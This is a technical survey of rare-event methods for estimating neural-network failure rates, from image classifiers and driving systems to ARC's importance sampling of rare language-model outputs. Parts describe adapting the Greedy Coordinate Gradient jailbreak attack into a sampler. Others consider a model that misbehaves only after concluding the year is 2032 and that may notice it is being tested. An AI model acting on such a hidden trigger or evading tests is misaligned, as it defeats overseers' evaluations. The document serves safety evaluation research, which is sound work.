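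## First failure estimates for image classifiers and driving systems, 2018 to 2023

In 2018, machine-learning researchers began to apply rare-event methods from physics and engineering to neural networks, including those in image classifiers, simulated robots and self-driving cars. Physics determines a molecule's reference distribution, but these researchers had to choose their own, such as small random changes to a photograph or the traffic on a stretch of highway. The failure rates they estimated hold only for the distribution they chose. They could often run their systems millions or billions of times, which let them check many of their estimates against naive sampling.

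### Subset simulation

Splitting estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones. The *Subset sampling method* page in the documentation for OpenTURNS, a statistics library, traces the idea to Kahn and Harris's 1951 work in neutron physics. *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (Au and Beck, 2001) developed a version for structural engineering and tested it on a model of a five-storey building in an earthquake.

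Subset simulation needs a score that rises as a case gets closer to failure. Zuev, Beck and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities*, set out the algorithm:

1. Draw $N$ cases from the reference distribution and compute their scores.
2. Set a threshold so that a fixed share $p_0$ of the cases, usually a tenth, score above it. Keep those cases and discard the rest.
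3. Start a short Markov chain (a sequence of small random changes) from each case kept. Accept changes at the rate that preserves the reference distribution, but reject any that would take the score below the threshold. With $p_0 = 0.1$, each chain has ten members, which brings the total back to $N$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a share $p_0$ of the cases are failures.

If this takes $j$ thresholds and $N_F$ of the last $N$ cases are failures, the estimate is

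$$\hat\mu = p_0^{\,j}\,\frac{N_F}{N}.$$

Suppose $N = 1{,}000$ and, after three thresholds, 300 of the cases are failures. The estimate is $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.3 = 3 \times 10^{-4}$. This takes 3,700 runs, 1,000 at the start and 900 after each threshold, because the 100 cases kept each time already have scores. If the cases were independent, the relative error would be about 17%. Naive sampling would need about 114,000 runs to reach the same error, and 3,700 naive runs would produce about one failure. The first three factors are exactly 0.1 by construction, so their random error comes from where the thresholds fall.

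The savings grow as failures get rarer. A rate of $10^{-9}$ takes nine factors and 8,200 runs, with an error of about 28% in the ideal case, whereas naive sampling would need about 12 billion runs. In practice the error is larger because members of the same chain resemble each other. Au and Beck found that the ordinary Metropolis algorithm hardly moves when a system has many variables. Their method therefore accepts or rejects a proposed change to each variable separately, then checks the score of the combined result. Zuev and colleagues calculate that any $p_0$ between 0.1 and 0.3 is about as efficient as the best choice.

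Splitting uses no importance weights, so all the cases in the final set count equally, and the failures among them are approximately draws from the failure posterior. However, splitting depends heavily on the score. If some failures are surrounded by cases with unremarkable scores, an early threshold can eliminate every case that might have led to them. According to OpenTURNS, there are known counterexamples in which subset simulation doesn't converge to the true probability.

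### Splitting for image classifiers

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, used splitting to measure how often small random changes to an input make a network fail. They preferred it to importance sampling, which they considered unsuitable for inputs with many dimensions. For an image classifier, let $z_i(x)$ be the network's raw output for class $i$, and let $c$ be the class it assigns to the original image. Their score is

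$$s(x) = \max_{i \neq c}\,\bigl[z_i(x) - z_c(x)\bigr],$$

which is negative as long as class $c$ wins and reaches zero when another class catches up. The reference distribution is uniform over all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$. The failure rate is therefore the share of nearby images that the network classifies differently from the original.

This rate can be exactly zero, in which case subset simulation would never stop. Webb and colleagues therefore made the program stop and report zero once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum.

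The first test used a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification (exhaustive mathematical checking) had already shown that 172 of the network's 500 safety properties could be violated and the other 328 could not. With 10,000 cases per round and 1,000 Markov steps per case, splitting found violations of all 172 and none of the 328. Ten billion naive draws found no violations of the eight properties with the rarest violations, so their violation rates are probably below about $3 \times 10^{-10}$. A typical splitting run took three seconds, compared with three minutes for naive sampling.

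Webb and colleagues found that the two methods' estimates agreed closely at their preferred settings for properties with violation rates above $10^{-6.5}$, or about 3 in 10 million. Keeping half the cases at each threshold instead of a tenth noticeably biased the estimates, especially with short Markov chains. For much rarer violations, the verifier can show that they exist but not how common they are.

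They also tested larger networks:

- For handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), they used networks with two hidden layers of 256 units and compared splitting with 5 billion naive draws. The photographs, which have about four times as many inputs, needed longer chains for similar accuracy.
- For a harder photograph dataset, CIFAR-100, they used a network with about 2 million parameters. Memory limited them to 300 cases per round. For the naive benchmark they used 5 million draws, which took about an hour per estimate.

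The estimates agreed wherever $\epsilon$ was large enough for naive sampling to produce failures.

The smallest number in the paper is $e^{-250}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-109}$. It is a cutoff rather than a measured failure rate, and it comes from an experiment that tracked a digit classifier while it was trained to resist small perturbations. After about 20 rounds of this training, the classifier began to lose resistance to perturbations three times larger than those used in training. Reaching the cutoff takes about 108 thresholds. If the true share above each one were 0.11 instead of 0.10, the estimate would be about 30,000 times too low, and naive sampling could not reveal the error.

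Papers on classifier robustness still cited this approach in 2024, including *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, and researchers have since adapted splitting to text.

### Learning from weaker agents

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind studied agents whose tests give only a pass or a fail. They argued that subset simulation would work poorly without a graded score. For one agent, a simulated humanoid that fails by falling over, the lowest head height might have served as a score, but they didn't try this. Instead of subset simulation, they trained a neural network to predict the probability $f(x)$ that the agent fails from starting condition $x$.

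Collecting enough failures from the final agent to train this predictor would take too many episodes. The median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, after training for fewer than 300,000. Earlier versions of the agent fell much more often, and the training records already contained their falls. Uesato and colleagues trained the predictor on those records, with the stage of training as an extra input, and used it to predict where the final agent would fail.

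They then drew starting conditions from the proposal

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}.$$

The square root appears because the outcome is partly random even when the tester fixes the starting condition. The variance of the estimate depends on $\sum_x p(x)^2 f(x)/q(x)$, which is smallest when $q$ is proportional to $p\sqrt f$. If one start fails 1% of the time and another 0.01%, the optimal ratio $q/p$ is 10 times as large for the first, although it fails 100 times as often.

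To sample from $q$, the program draws a start from $p$ and keeps it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, repeating until it keeps one. It runs the agent only from the start it keeps. A failure has weight $Z/\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $Z$ is the average of $\sqrt f$ over many draws from $p$, which take little compute. Multiplying $f$ by a constant changes neither the proposal nor the weights, so only the relative risks given by the predictor need to be right.

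Uesato and colleagues tested this on the humanoid and on a car in a racing simulator, where hitting a wall counted as a failure. They randomly varied the humanoid's starting pose and the shape of the car's track.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find one failure, naive (median agent) | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find one failure, with predictor (median agent) | 5 | 33 |
| Episodes to estimate the rate, naive | 11,000 | 510,000 |
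| Episodes to estimate the rate, with predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

An estimate counted as successful if it came within a factor of three of the true rate in 95% of repetitions. The true rates came from naive sampling, with 5 million episodes for driving (accurate to within about 5%) and 20 million for the humanoid (accurate to within about 20%). This strong benchmark makes it unlikely that the predictor badly neglected a common kind of failure.

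For the humanoid, the predictor reduced the testing needed to find a failure about 3,100-fold, but reduced the testing needed to estimate the failure rate only 34-fold. The second reduction was smaller because estimating the rate requires finding all the common kinds of failure in roughly known proportions, while a search can stop after one easily found failure.

The method assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to how its weaker versions failed. Uesato and colleagues also tried simply rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. For one humanoid agent, none of these made the final version fail, though it still fell when started from other conditions. They suggest running naive sampling alongside the predictor and using the naive estimate if naive sampling finds several failures, which at most doubles the computation.

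They also used the estimates to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Naive sampling produced no failures for 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those. With the predictor, they picked a version that failed less than a third as often as the one they would have picked using naive sampling.

### The cross-entropy method

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, estimated how often a simulated self-driving car gets dangerously close to another vehicle. Each run placed the car and five others on 2 km of Interstate 80 in California. Neural networks trained to imitate people in recorded traffic drove the other five cars, and 404 of the networks' weights were varied at random to represent different driving styles. The researchers measured how dangerous each run was by its shortest time to collision.

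They used the cross-entropy method, which fits a proposal $q_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$ to the failure posterior by reducing the forward KL divergence. It works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of cases from the current $q_\theta$.
2. Set a temporary threshold that only the most dangerous cases pass (the top 1% in their main experiment). If that threshold is stricter than the real one, use the real one.
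3. Weight the cases that pass by $p(x)/q_\theta(x)$ and fit a new $\theta$ to them, keeping part of the old $\theta$ for stability.
4. Repeat until the proposal produces dangerous cases often, then draw a fresh sample and apply the ordinary importance-sampling estimator.

Like subset simulation, this method approaches the failure through a series of easier thresholds, but it also produces an explicit formula for the proposal, which subset simulation does not. The tester can use the formula to draw independent cases and compute their weights.

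O'Kelly and colleagues compared it with naive sampling for a car that navigates by lidar (laser ranging). The table gives their estimated probabilities in units of $10^{-6}$, with standard errors.

| Time to collision below | Naive, 1.3 million runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs | Naive, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 20 ± 14 |
| 0.15 s | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 66.1 ± 15 | 100 ± 32 |
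| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 |

The cross-entropy method is more precise than naive sampling for the rarest events and about equally precise at 0.20 seconds. But this comparison leaves out the 500,000 runs used to learn the proposal, in 100 rounds of 5,000. Naive sampling with all 600,000 runs would have given a standard error of about $4.6 \times 10^{-6}$ at 0.14 seconds, roughly half that of the cross-entropy estimate. The method therefore saves runs only if learning the proposal takes few runs or the tester can reuse it.

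Learning required less simulation in their main experiment, which tested a car that steers from camera images. They used 20,000 runs to learn a proposal and 50,000 to estimate the probabilities, and found up to 18 times as many dangerous events as with naive sampling. They had no large naive benchmark to check their estimates for this car. The estimates were 33% to 56% lower than those from 50,000 naive runs, which could mean that the proposal undersampled some kinds of danger. This is weak evidence, since the naive estimates were noisy and the estimates at all four thresholds used the same samples.

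The choice of score also affected which dangers were found. Time to collision was measured from the centre of the car, so sideswipes produced lower times than front or rear collisions and were common among the cases rated most dangerous.

### Training traffic to cause crashes

Driving researchers next used deep learning to build the biased sampling distribution, as in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022). The largest reduction in testing came from *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), by Feng, Sun and colleagues. They trained the surrounding vehicles to cause crashes, then weighted each crash by how likely it would have been in normal traffic.

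A drive contains hundreds of decisions by other drivers, and its importance weight is the product of a ratio for each one:

$$w(x) = \prod_k \frac{p(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)},$$

where $u_k$ is the manoeuvre at step $k$ and $s_k$ the traffic situation. If the proposal changed every decision, these products would become extremely uneven. Feng and colleagues left almost all decisions at their natural probabilities, so that their ratios equal 1. At critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening car makes a dangerous manoeuvre.

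They trained this network by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for crashes that have large weights, because those add most to the variance. Most moments on the road contain no information about crashes, so they removed those moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. This removed 99.8% of the steps in the basic highway test.

In each drive of that test, a simulated car travelled 400 metres on a two-lane highway. About 0.3% of drives in the trained traffic ended in a crash, roughly 20,000 times the rate of 1.58 in 10 million in normal traffic. After weighting, the crash rate from the trained traffic matched the normal-traffic rate within the precision of the test. Estimating the normal-traffic rate to within 30% took about 91,000 drives on average, compared with 190 million for naive sampling. Those 91,000 drives included roughly 290 crashes but gave only the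 precision of about 30 equally weighted ones, so the weights were still quite uneven.

Feng and colleagues simulated 234 million drives in normal traffic as the ground truth. At the measured crash rate, these would produce only about 37 crashes, giving the estimated rate a relative error of about 16%. That is enough to confirm the overall rate to within a few tens of per cent, but it is weak evidence for their claim that the method also gets the frequency of each type of crash right.

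They also tried gathering training data with the same network they were training. Crashes became much more frequent during training, but the final estimate was too low. They fixed this by gathering the data with a separate policy that didn't change during training.

The final tests used a real car on two tracks, with simulated traffic added to its sensor data. Reaching the same precision took 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million naive drives on each. These savings are larger than in simulation, but nobody can run 20 million physical tests to check the estimates. The trained traffic also varied only vehicle movements and road layouts, so the estimates don't cover hazards such as bad weather.

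### Separate failure regions

A learned proposal can miss whole regions of failures. In *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020) explain why neural networks make this likely. They study piecewise-linear models, which include networks of ReLU units (units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged). Such a model can have many separate failure regions, each with its own most likely point.

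Biased sampling can underestimate a failure rate when the proposal distribution rarely samples some of the failures. This can happen even in a model with two ReLU units, where one computes $x$ when it is positive, the other computes $-x$ when it is negative, and their sum is $|x|$. Suppose $x$ follows a standard normal distribution and the model fails when $|x| \geq 4$. The true failure rate is $6.3 \times 10^{-5}$, half from each side. A tester who knows only about the failures near $+4$ might use a normal distribution centred there as the proposal. About half the draws would be failures, and 10,000 draws would give a reweighted estimate of about $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ with an apparent error of 2%. This is half the true rate, but the tester could not tell that from the sample.

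This proposal gives an unbiased estimate because it can produce values below $-4$. But the chance of this is about $6 \times 10^{-16}$ per draw, and each such value would have a weight of at least 26 billion. A single one among the 10,000 draws would raise the estimated probability above two million. In practice, such a value almost never appears, so the estimate is almost always too low.

Bai and colleagues' remedy is to find every such point before sampling. For a standard normal input, the procedure is:

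1. Find the failure closest to the mean, which is the most likely one. Call it $a_1$.
2. Draw the plane through $a_1$ at right angles to the line from the mean, and exclude everything beyond it from the search.
3. Find the most likely failure in what remains, and repeat until no failures are left.
4. Sample from an equal mixture of normal distributions centred on the $r$ points found.

They call these dominating points. The planes ensure that no failure has a weight above $r\,e^{-\|a_1\|^2/2}$. In the $|x|$ example, the search finds $+4$ and then $-4$, so the largest possible weight is about 0.0007. Bai and colleagues proved that, as the failure threshold rises, the relative variance of the estimate grows at most polynomially, while that of naive sampling grows exponentially.

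Bai and colleagues search using mixed-integer programming, an optimisation technique that can handle exactly whether each ReLU unit is on or off. The search is difficult because the number of on-off combinations can double with each added unit, even though the number of variables grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

They tested the method on classifiers that use ten input features to distinguish gamma rays from background in telescope data. For random noise around one data point, a random forest of ten decision trees had 53 dominating points, and a network with 40 hidden units had 217. With 50,000 draws, the confidence intervals were narrow. They report no naive benchmark for these classifiers, but on toy problems with two inputs, their estimates matched a simpler importance sampler's.

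The method requires full access to the model's parameters, and its inputs must follow a normal distribution or a mixture of normal distributions. Prompts don't meet this second requirement because they are sequences of discrete tokens, and language models are too large for an exhaustive search for failure regions. Later researchers kept the weighted estimator and the use of mixtures, but without a complete list of failure regions, they can't rule out that a language model has some they haven't found.

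## Reweighting prompts to small language models, 2024

Wu and Hilton (2024) applied importance sampling to language models small enough that the estimates could be checked against brute force. They worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation in Berkeley that studies how AI systems behave in the worst case. The "failure" in their experiments was harmless. They picked a token in advance, and the model failed if it rated that token the most likely to come next after a random prompt.

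After a prompt $x$, a language model gives every token $i$ in its vocabulary a raw score $M_i(x)$, called a logit. With deterministic decoding, the token with the highest logit wins. For a target token $t$, the failure rate is therefore

$$\mu = \Pr_{x \sim p}\bigl[M_t(x) > M_i(x) \text{ for all } i \neq t\bigr].$$

Each position in the prompt draws its token independently from its own list of frequencies, so $p(x) = p_1(x_1)\,p_2(x_2)\cdots p_k(x_k)$. Most of the resulting prompts are word salad. Wu and Hilton used eight such distributions:

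| Name | Tokens | What the prompts contain |
|---|---|---|
| hex | 33 | Hexadecimal characters |
| camel | 33 | Capitalised word fragments common in Python code |
| colon | 34 | Python tokens, ending with a colon |
| if | 34 | Python tokens, starting with "if" |
| caps | 21 | "He screamed:" or "She screamed:", then capital letters and punctuation |
| english | 26 | English words and punctuation in random order |
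| spanish | 25 | Spanish words and fragments in random order |
| icl | 29 | "A for", a random word starting with A, "R for", and so on, ending with a random letter and "for" |

They developed their methods on the first four and tested them on the last four only after settling the details. The results were similar on both sets, so the methods were probably not overfitted to the first four.

### ITGIS: tilting each position

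Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the positions independent but changes how often each token appears:

$$q_i(x_i) \propto p_i(x_i)\, e^{s_i(x_i)/T}.$$

The score $s_i(v)$ estimates how much putting token $v$ at position $i$ raises the target's logit. It comes from the gradient, the slope of the logit with respect to the input. One backward pass gives a linear estimate for every single-token substitution, about 1.6 million of them for a 33-token prompt and a vocabulary of 48,262. ITGIS averages these estimates over many prompts drawn from $q$.

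The temperature $T$ controls the strength of the tilt. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) points out that $T$ is unrelated to the temperature at which the model picks its output, which is zero throughout. A high $T$ keeps $q$ close to $p$, and a low $T$ concentrates the probability on the few tokens with the best scores. For a given score, this form of $q$ maximises the average score minus $T$ times the KL divergence from $p$, so a higher $T$ penalises departures from the reference distribution more heavily.

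The definition is circular, because the scores are averages over $q$ and $q$ depends on the scores. Wu and Hilton get round this by refining both together:

1. Set every score to zero, so that the first batch of prompts comes from $p$ itself.
2. Draw a batch from the current $q$ and compute the ordinary importance-sampling estimate from it.
3. Average the gradients over the batch and add them to a running average, in which each batch counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it.
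4. Tilt the token frequencies with the new scores and repeat. The final answer is the average of all the batches' estimates.

The proposal for each batch is fixed before the batch is drawn, so every batch gives an unbiased estimate and so does their average. The proposal $q$ also covers every prompt possible under $p$, because an exponential is never zero. But a prompt's weight is the product of the weights at each position. If a prompt contains ten tokens that $q$ makes twice as common as $p$ does, and the rest are unchanged, its weight is $1/2^{10}$, or about 1/1,000. A failing prompt that avoids the favoured tokens has a correspondingly large weight and is very rarely drawn.

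A more basic weakness is that ITGIS scores tokens one at a time. Wu and Hilton give the example of a target logit that is high only when the last two tokens match. If all tokens are equally common, every token gets the same score when averaged over the other position, so the tilt leaves the sampling distribution unchanged.

### MHIS: walking through whole prompts

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the entire prompt by the target's logit:

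$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{M_t(x)/T}.$$

Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, because it doesn't factor into a separate distribution for each token position. MHIS instead takes a random walk through prompts, changing one token at a time, so that in the long run it visits each prompt $x$ with frequency $q(x)$.

Wu and Hilton took the moves from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack that uses gradients to find text that jailbreaks a model. Each step works like this:

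1. Pick a random position $i$ and compute the gradient $g$ of the target logit there.
2. Draw a replacement token $x'_i$ with probability proportional to $p_i(x'_i)\,e^{g_{x'_i}/T}$, which favours tokens that look likely to raise the logit. Call the edited prompt $x'$.
3. Run the model on $x'$ and compute the ratio

$$r = \frac{p_i(x'_i)}{p_i(x_i)}\; e^{[M_t(x') - M_t(x)]/T}\; \frac{\phi(x \mid x')}{\phi(x' \mid x)},$$

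where $\phi(x' \mid x)$ is the chance of suggesting $x'$ from $x$.

4. Accept or reject $x'$ by the Metropolis rule, with $r$ as the acceptance ratio.

The last factor in $r$ is Hastings's addition to the Metropolis algorithm. The gradient makes the walk much more likely to propose some changes than their reverses. This factor corrects for that, so a bad gradient slows the walk down but doesn't change the distribution it converges to. The early steps still depend on the starting prompt, so MHIS discards them.

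MHIS works on the matching-tokens example. If the prompt currently ends in "cat dog", the gradient at the last position favours replacing "dog" with "cat", because the gradient depends on the preceding word.

### The missing constant

The weight of a failure is $p(x)/q(x) = Z e^{-M_t(x)/T}$, where $Z = \sum_x p(x)\,e^{M_t(x)/T}$ is the constant that makes $q$ add up to 1. As with molecules, the sum has too many terms to calculate. The obvious way to estimate it is to average $e^{M_t/T}$ over fresh prompts from $p$, but that uses up model calls. Wu and Hilton used the identity

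$$Z = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\bigl[e^{-M_t(x)/T}\bigr]},$$

which holds because multiplying $q(x)$ by $e^{-M_t(x)/T}$ leaves $p(x)/Z$, and $p$ adds up to 1. The walk has already supplied the draws from $q$. (The last line of their published pseudocode prints the weight upside down, as $e^{M_t/T}/Z$. The formula in their text is the right one.)

Putting the estimate of $Z$ into the weights gives

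$$\hat\mu = \frac{\sum_j e^{-M_t(x_j)/T} f(x_j)}{\sum_j e^{-M_t(x_j)/T}}.$$

This is Torrie and Valleau's 1977 formula with the bias $w = e^{M_t/T}$, so MHIS is umbrella sampling with a single window and the target's logit as the score. Like their method, it works only if the walk reaches both failures and ordinary cases.

This requirement limits how strong the tilt can be. Suppose the target's logit is normally distributed over ordinary prompts, and a failure occurs whenever it is at least five standard deviations above average. The failure rate is then $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$. Lowering $T$ shifts the distribution upwards. If it shifts by five standard deviations, half the prompts on the walk are failures, but only one in 3.5 million has a below-average logit. A walk of 65,536 steps will almost certainly miss the prompts that determine $Z$, and the estimate will typically be several times too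 high. If the distribution shifts by only 2.5 standard deviations, about 0.6% of the prompts are failures and another 0.6% have below-average logits. With independent steps, the relative error would be about 10%, compared with about 730% for naive sampling.

Real logits are less well behaved, and successive steps of the walk resemble each other. Wu and Hilton report that how they estimated $Z$ made little difference in practice, because most of the error had other sources.

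Another possible drawback of their score is that adding the same amount to every logit raises $M_t$ without changing which token ranks highest, so the walk can reach higher scores without getting closer to a failure. Webb and colleagues avoided this with their image classifiers by scoring the gap between the two competing classes.

### The test

Wu and Hilton used three transformers of the same design, with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and code. They ran $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random prompts for each of the 24 combinations of model and prompt distribution, roughly 100 billion in total. For each combination, they then chose 256 target tokens at random from those with measured rates between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. This gave them 6,144 known failure rates to test against, far more than any of the studies of driving systems had.

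Each estimate had a budget of $2^{16}$ (65,536) model calls, and the benchmark used 65,536 times as many. At a failure rate of $10^{-7}$, naive sampling with that budget has a 0.7% chance of seeing at least one failure. The chance approaches one half only near the top of the range of failure rates.

The benchmark's measured rates are unreliable for the rarest tokens. A token with a rate of $10^{-9}$ wins about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, so its measured rate has a relative error of nearly 50%. The selection rule, which requires five wins, also admits some tokens by chance. A token with a true rate of $5 \times 10^{-10}$ would qualify about 7% of the time, and the rate used as its ground truth would then be at least twice the real one. These problems matter little at rates of $10^{-7}$ and above, where the error is 5% or less.

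### How they scored the estimates

Squared error is useless here, since estimating $10^{-6}$ for a rate of $10^{-9}$ is off by a factor of a thousand and yet has a tiny squared error. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss,

$$D(\mu, \hat\mu) = \frac{\mu}{\hat\mu} - \ln\frac{\mu}{\hat\mu} - 1,$$

which depends only on the ratio of the true rate to the estimate and is zero when they agree. It is also a proper scoring rule: someone unsure of the rate gets the lowest expected loss by reporting their average belief. It treats the two directions very differently.

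| Estimate | Loss |
|---|---|
| 100 times too low | 94.4 |
| 10 times too low | 6.7 |
| Exact | 0 |
| 10 times too high | 1.4 |
| 100 times too high | 3.6 |

This asymmetry arguably suits a safety test, because missing a failure is usually worse than raising a false alarm. Wu and Hilton also scored the methods by squared error on a logarithmic scale, which penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, and got the same ranking.

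The samplers often returned an estimate of exactly zero, for which the loss is infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore passed every estimate $\hat\mu$ through a correction $a\hat\mu^c + b$, choosing $a$, $b$ and $c$ to minimise the loss separately for each method and prompt distribution. They scored each token using a correction fitted only to the other tokens. With this correction, a naive sampler that always returns zero gets the same score as the best constant guess.

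The correction makes the published losses harder to interpret than they look. It uses the true failure rates of other tokens, which a tester in the field wouldn't have. It also hides systematic errors: a sampler whose raw estimates were always 100 times too low would get a perfect score with $a = 100$. The losses therefore measure how well the raw estimates predict the true rates after calibration against a few hundred known answers. That is enough to compare methods, but it doesn't establish how far to trust a single uncorrected estimate, which is all that someone estimating an unknown failure rate would have.

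### Results, and why MHIS overtakes ITGIS

Both samplers clearly beat the constant guess. They also beat quadratic logit decomposition, ARC's own method for extrapolating from a model's activations without searching for failures. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones.

Wu and Hilton's explanation is that a larger model is harder to approximate with a straight line and reacts more to combinations of tokens, which ITGIS can't represent. This is plausible, and the differences between prompt distributions give it some support. MHIS did better on the icl prompts, where the outcome depends on a pair of distant positions because the last letter can match an earlier one and the model can copy the word that followed it. But MHIS also did better on hex, where no such pairing is obvious, and ITGIS did much better on spanish. The trend is only suggestive because it comes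 from three model sizes.

Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary of the work, says that more advanced samplers than these two, such as twisted sequential Monte Carlo, might have done better, and that the splitting method of Webb and colleagues could be adapted to prompts. The researchers didn't try these methods because they were more interested in ones that avoid searching. So if anything, the experiment understates how well search can work.

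A later attempt to improve MHIS had trouble with a bigger model. Cao, Betancourt and colleagues, in *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, a poster at an AAAI workshop in January 2026, tried to reduce the computation the walk needs. Ordinary MHIS runs a full forward and backward pass for every suggested edit, even those the walk then rejects. Their version first applies a quick gradient-based test to each edit and runs the model only on those that pass. This cut the running time on the one-layer model by 16.4% with about the same accuracy, and also saved time with two and four layers.

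On GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, the original and the faster version both gave estimates far from the truth, mostly too low. Cao and colleagues suspect that with $2^{16}$ calls and rates near $10^{-9}$, the walk seldom reached the failures and the effective sample size was tiny. Low estimates are what you would expect from a walk that misses failures. GPT-2 is very small by 2026 standards, so a 16% saving matters little if the walk stops working at that size.

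### Any attack can become an estimator, on one condition

Wu and Hilton conclude from MHIS that any red-teaming method can be turned into an estimator of failure rates, as long as the tester can compute the importance weights. As a proof of concept, they turned Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which was built to find one prompt that works, into a sampler with known relative frequencies.

The condition is hard to meet with the original attack, where $q(x)$ is the probability that the whole search ends at the prompt $x$. The search takes many steps and can reach the same prompt by an enormous number of routes, so computing $q(x)$ would mean adding up the probabilities of all of them. MHIS avoids this by using the attack only to propose moves and the acceptance rule to decide whether to make them, which guarantees a $q$ with a simple formula. However, the search is slower and keeps returning to prompts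 it has already found, and the guarantee holds only once the walk has run long enough to mix.

A successful attack alone gives little information about the failure rate. If an attack has no randomness and always ends at the same failing prompt, then $q(x) = 1$ there and the estimated failure rate is $p(x)$. For 30 independent tokens with a typical probability of 1/100 each, that is $10^{-60}$. This is a valid lower bound on the failure rate, but it is consistent with both a rate of $10^{-5}$ and one of $10^{-50}$.

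Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the project, distinguished estimation from adversarial training, in which developers train a model on the prompts that broke it. Adversarial training may only need to reproduce what a particular adversary could find, while an estimator has to cover the failures broadly and in proportion.

The tester also needs $p(x)$, which is unknown for real users' prompts. Wu and Hilton suggest defining the distribution with a second generative model, whose token probabilities would give $p(x)$. ITGIS would need changes to use such a distribution, because it relies on tokens being independent. MHIS could use one in principle, but drawing the replacement tokens would be harder.

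Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes a different reference distribution. It treats the red team as a random process that produces prompts, and the goal is to estimate the probability that this process produces a failure. This probability is meaningful even if the red team has never found a failure. It gives some indication of what an attacker with a thousand times the budget would find, but it isn't the failure rate for ordinary users.

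The failures in the experiment were also artificial, since a developer could simply block a particular token if it were dangerous. Wu and Hilton argue that the formal setting is broader than it looks. For example, "the model writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4 answers yes when asked whether the code contains bugs. This makes a vague failure precise, but MHIS uses gradients to search for inputs with higher scores, and a yes or no from another company's model provides neither gradients nor a graded score.

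### When the search can't succeed

Importance sampling with any $q$ gives an estimate of zero unless at least one draw is a failure. Wu and Hilton regard this as its fundamental weakness and illustrate it with SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 bits. Changing one character of the input scrambles the whole output, and nobody knows a substantially faster way than guessing to find an input that produces a given output.

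Suppose a model computes SHA-256 of its prompt and fails if the result starts with 40 zeros. Treating the output as random bits gives a failure rate of $2^{-40}$, or about $9 \times 10^{-13}$, in one line of arithmetic. Finding a failing prompt would take about a trillion guesses. Gradients don't help, because no prompt is nearly a failure, so MHIS would search aimlessly and estimate a failure rate of zero. If failure required all 256 bits to match, the rate would be about $10^{-77}$ and no feasible search would find a failing prompt.

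Hilton's more realistic alternative to a failure triggered by a hash function is a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. A red-teamer could change the dates on some newspaper articles, but a capable model might spot other inconsistencies and realise that it was being tested. To trigger the failure, the tester has to forge evidence that convinces the model, which could be very hard even if such evidence will be readily available in the real 2032.

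How much this objection matters depends on whether trained models contain failures of this kind, which Wu and Hilton's experiment can't settle. Every target token had won at least five times in their benchmark, so random guessing with enough computation was sure to find a failure. In the small models, gradients usually guided the search. The GPT-2 result suggests that search can also fail when the model is larger but the computing budget is not. In either case, the tester gets an estimate that is zero or far too low.

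## Estimating a failure rate without finding a failure, 2024 to 2026

In the SHA-256 example, the tester could calculate the failure rate without seeing a failure by assuming that the output bits are independent. Since 2024, researchers have tried to do this for language models in several ways, by measuring something common and extrapolating to something rare. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give another reason to extrapolate, which is that importance sampling and splitting deliberately produce many failures, and severe failures may be dangerous even in a test.

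### Recombining activations

Wu and Hilton developed quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) alongside their importance samplers. It works on activations, the numbers a model computes internally on the way to its answer. The last step of the computation multiplies a vector of activations by a fixed matrix to get the logits, so this vector determines which token wins. QLD has four steps:

1. Run $n$ prompts from the reference distribution and record the vector for each. Whiten the vectors, which means shifting and rescaling them so that every direction has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two directions are correlated.
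2. Find the shortest whitened vector for which the target token wins. If the vectors followed a normal distribution, this would be the most likely failure, as with Bai and colleagues' dominating points.
3. Split each vector into $a$, the part along that direction, and $b$, the rest.
4. Pair every $a$ with every $b$ and count how often the target token wins:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^n f(a_i + b_j).$$

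The budget of 65,536 prompts gives 4.3 billion combinations, as many as there were prompts in the benchmark. QLD can therefore return estimates as low as $2.3 \times 10^{-10}$. The program doesn't need to check every combination, because for a given $b$ the winning values of $a$ form a single interval.

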